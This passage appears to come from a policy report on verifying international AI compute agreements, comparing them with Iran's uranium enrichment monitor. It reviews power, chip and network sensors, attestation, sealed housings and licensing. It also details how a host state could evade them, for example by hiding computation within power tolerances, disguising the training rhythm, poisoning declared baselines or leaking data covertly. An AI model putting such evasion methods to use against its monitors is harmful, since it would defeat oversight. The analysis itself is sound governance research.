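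A host can hide work in this uncertainty. Suppose the declared work could legitimately use anything from 1.0 to 1.5 units of energy per operation. The host declares 100 operations and runs them as efficiently as possible, using 100 units. The verifier has to accept any reading up to 150, which leaves 50 units for hidden work. If each hidden operation uses half a unit, the host can run 100 of them, as many as it declared.

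The chip also needs time for the hidden work, but that work can take less time in a faster number format. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If the declared 16-bit work fills half the day, the chip can do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could do 16-bit operations in a full day.

From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a verifier with only a power reading might be unable to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. This upper bound is cautious because it combines several worst cases that a host might not be able to achieve together. A host could still hide work equal to at least 41% of that capacity with a schedule designed to match the expected energy use. With much more access, including the ability to rerun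 the declared work under the same operating conditions, the verifier could reduce the upper bound to 5.9%.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

The table shows what a run at the former US reporting threshold would require on three generations of Nvidia chips. It assumes that the chips achieve 50% of their peak rate, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training. The A100's power was measured under load, while the H100 and B200 figures are rounded manufacturer's ratings. Cooling, networking and the rest of the servers would draw additional power.

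| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | About 990 trillion | About 2,250 trillion |
| Power per chip | 370 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Chip-hours needed | 178 million | 56 million | 25 million |
| Time on 20,000 chips | 371 days | 117 days | 51 days |
| Power of 20,000 chips | 7.4 MW | 14 MW | 20 MW |
| Total energy | 66 GWh | 39 GWh | 25 GWh |

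An electricity bill for 39 GWh could therefore come from a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, a run more than 50% larger on B200s, or four months of answering users' questions. The verifier needs to know at least which chips are on the site.

Power draw is a weak clue to whether the chips are doing training or inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which power peaked within about 3% of the maximum rating during training and within about 21% during inference. On the H100 site, those peaks would be about 13.6 MW and 11.1 MW. A host could remove the difference by capping the chips' power during training, which would slow the run.

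Power does somewhat better at limiting the size of a hidden run if the verifier has good access. A site that performs 10²⁶ operations at 50% of its peak rate could in theory perform 2 × 10²⁶ in the same time. For the A100 site, the three percentages above then give these amounts of hidden computation over 371 days:

- With a power reading alone, the verifier might be unable to exclude 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice the threshold.
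- The schedule that matches the expected energy would hide at least 0.8 × 10²⁶.
- With the most access, the verifier could limit hidden work to about 0.12 × 10²⁶.

At the last rate, the host would need more than eight years to hide a full run of 10²⁶ operations. A site ten times as large could hide one in about ten months, because the limit is a percentage of the site's capacity. The same percentage error therefore matters more as data centres grow.

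### The rhythm of training

Power readings are more useful for recognising training than for counting operations. When many chips train one model, they all compute for a moment and then pause to exchange results before the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power falling by around 30% in each pause. On the H100 site, that would be a swing of roughly 4 MW. Inference draws power less regularly because requests arrive and finish at different times.

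The software looks for the rhythm of a training run in a whole site's power draw and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations with no attempt at concealment, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third because the averaging smooths out the rhythm.

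The team then simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only large variations in the amount of work per step were effective. The best version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but a test that combined a full day of readings still caught 87% of 200 simulated runs. In 25 of the runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would have missed them however long the verifier watched.

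This concealment slows learning. In an experiment with a very small language model, the disguised run needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. It is unknown whether the increase would be the same for a large model. If it were, the 117-day run on H100s would take about 226 days.

All the power traces in this study were simulated, and the team had to build the inference part itself without checking it against measured traces. Traces from a real site could be messier. Some inference also runs in regular batches, and a chip's own power management can produce a slow rhythm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, and a host might install them for a legitimate reason, to protect the electricity grid. The verifier could then meter the batteries too.

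Even a verifier who correctly detects a training run learns little about its size. If an agreement banned all large-scale training at a site, the rhythm would be strong evidence of a breach. But if it allowed runs below 10²⁶ operations, the verifier would expect to see the rhythm anyway and would need another way to measure the total number of operations.

### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor next to a chip can pick up details that are lost in measurements of a whole site's power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before.

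Training was most recognisable when the chip updated the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. The hardest disguise to detect mixed occasional small updates into a stream of inference. Without earlier examples of this disguise, the software detected it in only 48–88% of recordings, but adding a rule based on the dip raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises in the study reduced training speed by 28–69%.

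Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, also on one H200. The software learned only from declared work and flagged anything else, so the verifier did not have to predict every disguise. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

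At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for hundreds of chips that change behaviour together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. Nobody appears to have tested this at the scale of a data centre.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of declared work completely hid one kind of disguised training. The software raised no extra false alarms and still caught undisguised training, so neither check would have revealed the problem to the verifier. The OLEM had a similar weakness if inspectors calibrated it with gas whose enrichment the operator had declared falsely.

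### Network traffic

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs thousands of chips working together, and they exchange a great deal of data because they combine their proposed changes to the weights after each step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one complete set of changes is 200 GB, while an answer to a user might be a few hundred kilobytes, including overhead.

A rule could limit how much data may pass between groups of chips, so that each group can serve users but the groups can't easily train one large model together. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explored limits of this kind in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Training and inference are harder to tell apart within a group, because developers also spread large models over several chips for inference. A host might also stay under the limit by redesigning its training to exchange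 data less often.

A verifier could also copy a sample of the traffic and check whether it fits the declared work. But the fastest links are often built into the same package as the chips, so Baker and colleagues expect that capturing all the traffic would require redesigned hardware. Devices further away would capture only part of it. No published experiment appears to show how well this method distinguishes training from inference.

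*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed design, which covers the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device at the boundary calculates a hash of everything that enters or leaves, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal them. The verifier keeps the hashes and the host keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks records at random, and a secure facility checks whether they match the hashes and the declared work.

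Random checks can be effective even if the total traffic is enormous. If the host has misreported one record in 1,000, a verifier who checks 3,200 records at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to about 27%.

This design aims to stop the results of a secret run from leaving, not to stop the run itself. It has to cover every connection, because a 500 GB model could leave through one unmonitored 100-gigabit-per-second cable in 40 seconds. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration version.

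### Counters on the chips

Engineers already use sensors built into AI chips to monitor the chips' condition. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Over 1,404 runs, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. This method needs no new instruments and does not reveal the model or its training data.

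The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the software, and ended with 20 families of disguise. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest families when the software had not seen them before. But it caught at least 99.6% of jobs that used several chips. That is encouraging for detecting large runs, although the tests used no more than eight chips at a time.

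The main problem is that the readings reach the verifier through software the host controls. The host could replay earlier readings from permitted work while the chips train something else. The OLEM may have had a milder version of this problem if its pressure signal came from the operator's gauge, because a false pressure would distort only one term in the calculation. A host that controls the counters can falsify the whole record, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will protect the counters from tampering.

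An earlier proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), would have the chips record more direct evidence. Built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, and the developer would keep records of each training run. An inspector could then check whether the recorded training produces the weights in the snapshot.

### Recomputing samples of the work

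A verifier can check a declared workload by repeating part of it on computers it trusts. For training, it can start from one saved version of the model, train it on the declared data and see whether the result matches the next saved version. For inference, it can run a sample of users' requests through the declared model and compare the answers with the original ones. Checking a random 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁴ operations.

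Honestly reported results do not always match exactly, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together.

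Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye* that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit when it is repeated. A verifier that accepts small differences gives a dishonest host some room to hide changes. Cankaya (2026) shows in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that exact matches are often possible if the host records details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled together. An emulator running on ordinary processors exactly reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip.

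Some software for compressed models still added numbers in an unpredictable order, so it gave different results each time. *DiFR* (2025) also argues that verifiers will still need statistical comparisons where providers use many combinations of chips and software. It is therefore realistic to require exact recomputation in a standardised data centre, but harder in a varied one.

Recomputation can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the declaration is complete. To check completeness, the verifier has to compare the declared work with the site's total capacity, much as nuclear inspectors compare the uranium that enters a plant with what leaves it. The weak point of this comparison is utilisation, the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on workload, hardware and software.

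The H100 site in the example provides 56 million chip-hours in 117 days. Suppose an honest host runs at only 40% utilisation and performs 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A verifier that assumes 50% utilisation can account for 45 million chip-hours, leaving 11 million unexplained. A dishonest host that ran at 50% and used those 11 million chip-hours for a secret run would leave the same gap. One fifth of the site's chip-hours are therefore in doubt, whereas the measurement error in the earlier example of uranium accountancy was 0.2%.

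A host could also make the list look complete by declaring work it never did. It might submit the same job twice with small changes, or include calculations the program never needs. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicates and checking intermediate results as well as final ones. They regard useless calculations as the hardest of these tricks to counter.

### Does more computation mean more danger?

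Even a perfect count of operations would be a less reliable measure of danger than the enrichment level. The same AI capability requires less computation over time, as Baker and colleagues note, because developers keep finding better algorithms.

Algorithmic progress is a serious objection to any fixed threshold. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. The 20,000 H100s in the example could then train it in just over four days, or 740 of them could do it in 117 days. If the enrichment level needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, it would drop from 90% to 3.3% in three years, and uranium enriched to the deal's cap of 3.67% would be enough for a bomb.

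Model weights are also easy to copy, so a data centre can run a dangerous model that it never trained. A sensor that detects only training would miss this. Enriched uranium can't be copied, and has to come from an enrichment plant or an existing stock.

Limiting computation still makes sense even though algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the same chips, because a developer with more chips has an advantage over one with the same algorithms. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need chips, so a limit on a company's total computation, including its experiments, might slow progress more than a limit on its largest single run.

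A threshold can also work without measuring danger precisely. An agreement could require developers to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation before they release it. The tests would assess the danger, and the sensors would help ensure that nobody trained a large model without declaring it. In Iran, one instrument could check the agreed limit directly because the enrichment level was itself the quantity of concern.

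The threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, which would bring more sites under inspection and leave less room for measurement error. Baker and colleagues therefore expect sensors outside the chips to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, when dangerous models still require very large amounts of computation. After that, verification would depend more on access to the chips, or on society getting better at withstanding misuse.

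### Undeclared data centres

None of these sensors can detect training at a site the verifier does not know about, just as the OLEM could not detect enrichment at an unknown site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that a country can use on its own from those that need the host to grant access. Sensors inside data centres need access, so finding hidden sites requires other methods.

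A site with 20,000 H100s would use at least 14 MW and give off nearly all of it as heat, which might be visible in infrared satellite images. But many industrial buildings use as much power, and a host could put the chips underground or divide them among smaller sites. Training across separate sites is becoming more practical, so searching for one large building is becoming less reliable.

Tracking the chips may be more effective. Shavit proposed monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of chips. The 2015 deal similarly let inspectors monitor the production of centrifuge parts. Tracking chips would be demanding, however. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so the 20,000 in the example would be only 1.0–1.3% of that year's supply.

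A verifier would also have to find out where chips sold before an agreement had gone. Inspectors in Iran faced the same problem with centrifuges after they lost access to the workshops' recordings. The verifier could ask owners to present their existing chips for registration, but it would need sales records, intelligence or whistleblowers to find any that were not presented.

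## Could seals and authenticated data links be trusted in an AI data centre?

Seals, signed records and data links could make it hard to secretly tamper with monitoring in an AI data centre, but nobody appears to have built and tested a complete system. In Iran, the IAEA had one online enrichment monitor (OLEM) to protect, and technicians serviced its equipment about every three months. A large data centre has thousands of servers, staff make repairs every day, and the cables carry commercial and military secrets. The host could also end the monitoring, as Iran did.

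### Sealing servers that break down

The OLEM's cabinet could stay shut for months, but AI chips fail too often for their enclosures to stay shut that long. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to roughly one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 20,000 H100 chips, like the example in the previous section, would have about ten failures a day.

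If staff had to open a server after each failure, they would break about 3,500 seals a year. Eight such sites would break as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. The actual number would be lower because restarting a server clears some faults. Reusable electronic seals would not need replacing after each repair, but an inspector would still have to check what the technician did each time.

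Inspectors could do this if they stayed on site. At half an hour per repair, ten repairs a day would take one inspector five hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready yet.

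The number of repairs behind each seal depends on how many chips share a housing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider everything from a housing for one chip to a sealed data centre. This table applies the Llama 3 failure rate to different sizes:

| Sealed unit | Chips inside | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 5.7 years |
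| One server | 8 | 260 days |
| One rack | 72 | 29 days |
| Whole site | 20,000 | 2.5 hours |

A housing around a single chip would rarely need opening, but engineers would have to fit it closely to each chip design. A housing around a rack is quicker to develop, but an intruder who defeats it reaches 72 chips at once.

The host could also leave failed chips in place and install spares. If every failure were permanent, a rack that had to keep 72 chips running for a year would need about 13 spares, or 18% more chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would normally be a significant burden. They put that threshold at 5% if regulations required the equipment and 20% if it had high-level support. Sealing whole racks for a year might therefore be affordable under a treaty that governments strongly wanted, but probably not otherwise.

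### Housings that reveal or respond to tampering

A tamper-evident housing leaves traces that an inspector can find later, while a tamper-responsive housing detects the intrusion and acts at once. The EOSS seal, for example, deletes its keys when somebody opens its case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a housing that would wipe the secret key the chip uses to sign its reports. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. The design keeps this mechanism separate from the processor that communicates with the outside, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A host that fears a foreign "kill switch" would want to check that separation.

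One version needs no battery. A conductive mesh runs through the walls, and the chip derives its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, which differ slightly in every housing. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the chip can no longer produce the key. The drawback is that deriving the key may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would add sensors that react within milliseconds but need power.

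Heat makes AI chips harder to seal than an OLEM. A modern chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the housing. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. Another option is a closed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Petrie and Aarne thought that a state could probably defeat even the best existing housings of this kind, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They did find four commercial devices, made to guard cryptographic keys, that had the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware and that nobody had publicly broken.

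*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this need not be fatal, because the right standard is the IAEA's aim of making tampering visible rather than impossible. A large secret training run needs many chips, so the host would have to open many housings undetected. If opening each one had only a 1% chance of leaving visible traces, the chance of opening 500 without leaving any would be about 0.7%. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A host that found a way to open housings without ever leaving traces could use it on all 500, so the IAEA's practice of combining different kinds of device would matter here too.

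Some of this hardware is under development. TamperSec, a start-up, makes enclosures intended to stop intruders from altering AI chips or disabling their built-in monitoring, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. Speakers at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described tests, using products anyone can buy, of a mechanism that destroys a graphics chip when a sensor detects tampering, and called it immediately deployable. An operator with 20,000 chips would first want to know how often it would destroy a chip by mistake.

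### Signed reports from the chip itself

The OLEM's computer could sign a reading, but an AI chip can go further and sign a statement about the program it is running. This is called attestation. It relies on a trusted execution environment, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines as an isolated part of a computer that protects data and code even if an attacker controls the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) sets out the procedure, which works roughly like this:

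1. The hardware calculates a hash of the program.
2. It calculates another hash that covers the program's public input and its result.
3. It signs both hashes with a key that belongs to the hardware platform.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the first hash with one calculated from the published program, and compares the second with the input and result it received.

A host could keep its training records secret and feed them into an agreed program that adds up the operations and reports only whether the total is below 10²⁶. The verifier would know that the agreed program had produced the answer, but would still need evidence that the records were genuine and complete.

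The verifier also has to know that a report is new. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a proof of concept described below, users send a fresh number that the hardware includes in its signed report, so an old report will not match. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a gap in this kind of freshness check in reference software for verifying signed device reports.

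A harder problem is that the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The IAEA controlled the OLEM and its seals, but the signature from an H100 ultimately depends on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip. A Chinese verifier would have to believe that no American agency had a copy of those keys, and American inspectors would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for monitoring built into chips.

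Attestation does not yet cover a large training run either. Petrie and Aarne described an early version from Nvidia that covered a single server. In April 2026, Ansari still considered the technology unable to handle work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had said wider support would come. Attestation was also not designed to withstand a skilled attacker who has the chip on a workbench, and a host government would have that access.

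Finally, a host could run ordinary software on the same chips without requesting a signed report. A report is therefore evidence only about declared work. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier needs reports covering all of every chip's running time, or a housing that prevents a chip from working without a report.

Companies have their own reasons to install much of this equipment. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* proposes signed proof that a machine runs the expected code, as part of a method for processing data that even the machine's operating system cannot read. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks and for chips that run only signed code, to protect valuable models from theft. An agreement could build on these measures, but they are designed to keep outsiders out. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's confidential computing blocks other devices from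 reading the chip's memory directly, which some monitoring designs would need to do.

### A network tap sees more than uranium

The OLEM's detector could reveal little beyond the state of the gas in one pipe, but a tap on a data centre's network could copy a company's model, its customers' questions or a military's plans. The verifier may be a rival government, so a promise of confidentiality would not be enough.

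*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists some of the precautions that hosts of nuclear inspections obtained to protect their secrets. Hosts could escort inspectors and examine their equipment on arrival, and some video cameras could not send live pictures abroad. During missile inspections, the host could put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker concludes that worries about secrecy in AI verification could become as manageable as they were in nuclear arms control if someone first develops private and secure ways to inspect chips.

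Hashes could serve the same purpose as the soft cover. If the network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues sent the verifier one 32-byte hash every second, it would send about 2.8 megabytes a day. A single 100-gigabit-per-second cable can carry about a petabyte a day, nearly 400 million times as much.

But the host needs to know that the device sends only hashes, and the verifier needs to know that the hashes are correct. The design uses passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre between two paths, so that both can check without trusting each other's processors. A splitter has no electronics that either side could secretly reprogram. The host uses one to watch everything sent to the verifier, and the verifier uses others to check the host's parts of the device.

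The device also has to stop the host from hiding messages in traffic that looks normal. Network messages contain some numbers that the sender can choose freely, so the device replaces them with random ones. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message there too, so the two sides produce them together. The host might pick 1011 and the verifier 0110. Each commits to its number before seeing the other's, for instance by sending a hash, so neither can steer the result. They then write a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they match, giving 1101. The device also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.

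Some leaks would remain, the largest through small variations in a model's answers that a verifier cannot reproduce exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would prevent most of this leakage. A host could also disguise signals as hardware failures, but at normal failure rates these would carry only about a kilobit a day, roughly the length of a text message. That is far too little to leak a model but could be enough to report the result of a secret experiment.

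Inspectors would also have to make sure that no cable bypasses the device and that there are no hidden radio links. For this they would need seals, cameras and site visits, which the IAEA also used in Iran.

The arrangement for storing data also resembles the one in Iran, where full recordings stayed on site, except that the verifier would hold hashes of the records outside the host's control. The host could still destroy its records or refuse to hand them over, but it could not rewrite them without creating a mismatch with the hashes.

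### A joint computer that answers yes or no

Someone eventually has to examine the secret data behind the hashes. Most proposals assign this to a separate computer that both sides have inspected and guard together. The host loads the records the verifier has picked, the computer repeats the work or runs an agreed test, and only the result is released. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure a tall order, because each side must be sure that the other has hidden nothing in the machine. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the machine small, which makes it easier to secure.

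Prototype software for this exists. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* describes a shared computer for parties that distrust each other. The parties first lock a list of the programs and data that each will contribute. Before handing anything over, they check a signed hardware report showing that the machine is genuine and uses the agreed list. The proof of concept still omits some cryptographic checks. The parties would also have to trust AMD, because its processors produce the signed report.

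*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype system that signs and logs what it discloses. The AI model starts only after the system has checked the chip's signed report. The developers captured the outgoing messages at the receiving end and found that they matched the declarations. They tested a working service rather than a treaty between states, but a joint verification computer would need the same function.

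A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but the answers to twenty well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among a million. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number.

Such answers would also be hard for the verifier to interpret and defend. If an OLEM reading had looked suspicious, the IAEA's analysts could have examined the gamma-ray spectrum behind it. A bare "no" from a sealed computer might mean a secret training run, a missing file or a different software version. The verifier would have little to show other governments, and the host could plausibly blame the machine. An agreement would need a procedure for disputed results that lets a few approved experts see more of the data.

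### What exists, and what the rest might cost

The simplest parts are ready, but the ones that could replace inspectors mostly are not. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are among the least mature.

| Part | State | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and ordinary seals | In use for other purposes | Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now |
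| Tamper-evident housing for AI chips | In development | 2–10 person-years of work, deployable within 1–3 years (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Signed reports from a single chip | On the market | Not secure enough against a state with physical access (Ansari) |
| Separate processor that checks the chip's work | Design | 2–4 person-years to assess existing parts, 10–40 to design a new one (Petrie and Aarne) |
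| Network tap that sends only hashes | Design | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Joint verification computer | Software prototypes | Development must start early (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Monitoring built into new chips | Proposal | 3.7–7.9 years until it reaches most frontier AI work (Petrie and Aarne) |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a complete system that fits existing chips would cost $10–100 million. Data centres could have it within two to four years if it proved easy to install. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for installation in less than two years. The OLEM, which built on earlier devices, took less than five years.

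To build monitoring into chips, manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread. Ansari also warns that such a change is practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

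These figures come mostly from people who want the equipment built, and they leave out the cost of inspectors. Baker's rough calculation from 2023, before the largest of today's sites existed, suggests that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

### If the host refuses

None of this equipment can force a host to keep it running. Iran withheld the OLEM's readings for 15 months and then had the device removed, while its centrifuges kept enriching uranium. Proposals for AI agreements include several measures meant to give a host more to lose by doing the same.

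Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or as a violation in itself. Other states could then respond without first proving that a secret training run took place. The monitoring clause of the 2015 nuclear deal contained no such rule.

Inspectors applying a presumption need a way to tell refusal from accidental failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send a message that all is well, and that inspectors investigate any chip that misses one. At the 20,000-chip site, about ten chips a day would stop sending messages for ordinary reasons. If 500 stopped at once, the cause might still be a power cut, but the agreement could give the host a fixed time, say 24 hours, to let inspectors in and show them the cause.

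Under a stronger proposal, each chip would need a signed licence to keep working, and the licensing body would renew it only if the monitoring data arrived. If Iran's centrifuges had worked this way, switching off the OLEM would have stopped enrichment. The host could load the chip licences by hand or through a one-way link, so the chips would not need an internet connection. In one scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a training run that normally takes 117 days would take 32 years.

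Governments may reject licences because whoever issues them could shut down another country's AI industry. Ansari considers this objection political rather than technical and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several countries could share the authority to issue them. A host might also remove the mechanism before refusing to cooperate, so licences depend on the housings described above.

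Koopmanschap and Barten describe a less automatic remedy. If inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, the host switches those chips off and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. As a last resort, the host shuts down the whole site. This is technically simple, because a data centre's power can be cut at one point, but it works only while the host lets inspectors stay. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside questions of sovereignty.

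States may also insist on a right to interrupt monitoring. Baker points out that START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. Under the treaty, suspensions were to be rare, but there was no limit on their number or length. Armed forces that depend on AI might ask for a similar clause, and a host could use it to hide a training run.

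Official plans are not yet this detailed. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) presents it as a call for world leaders to agree on safeguards. Independent checkers could test a finished model without sealing any servers. They would need access to data centres only if the compact also limited what countries may train.

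### How long a blackout could last

Any rule on refusal has to take effect before the host can do something dangerous. The 2015 deal's dispute procedure took 65 days without extensions, and Petrie and Aarne mention three months as an example of how long a chip's licence might last. The table shows how much training a host could do in those periods, using the previous section's assumptions and also assuming that ten times as many chips train ten times as fast.

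| Chips at the site | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Operations in 65 days | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 117 days | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 20,000 B200s | 51 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 200,000 H100s | 12 days | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 200,000 B200s | 5 days | 13 × 10²⁶ | 18 × 10²⁶ |

If 10²⁶ operations were the limit, a procedure as slow as the one for Iran would be adequate only for the smallest of these sites. At the largest, licences would have to expire within five days. Frequent renewals burden operators, but a one-way link could deliver them automatically.

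A host could also start with an advantage, as Iran did with its stock of 60% uranium. If it had legally trained a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, it would need only another 0.1 × 10²⁶ to reach the limit. That would take 12 days on 20,000 H100s or half a day on 200,000 B200s. If the agreement also restricted how the host used a model it already had, a violation could begin within minutes of the blackout.

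Repairing the record after a gap in monitoring would be harder in a data centre than in Iran. Inspectors who return to an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges. In a data centre they could count the chips and ask the host to account for the missing days, but a model trained in that time might be on a disk in another building.
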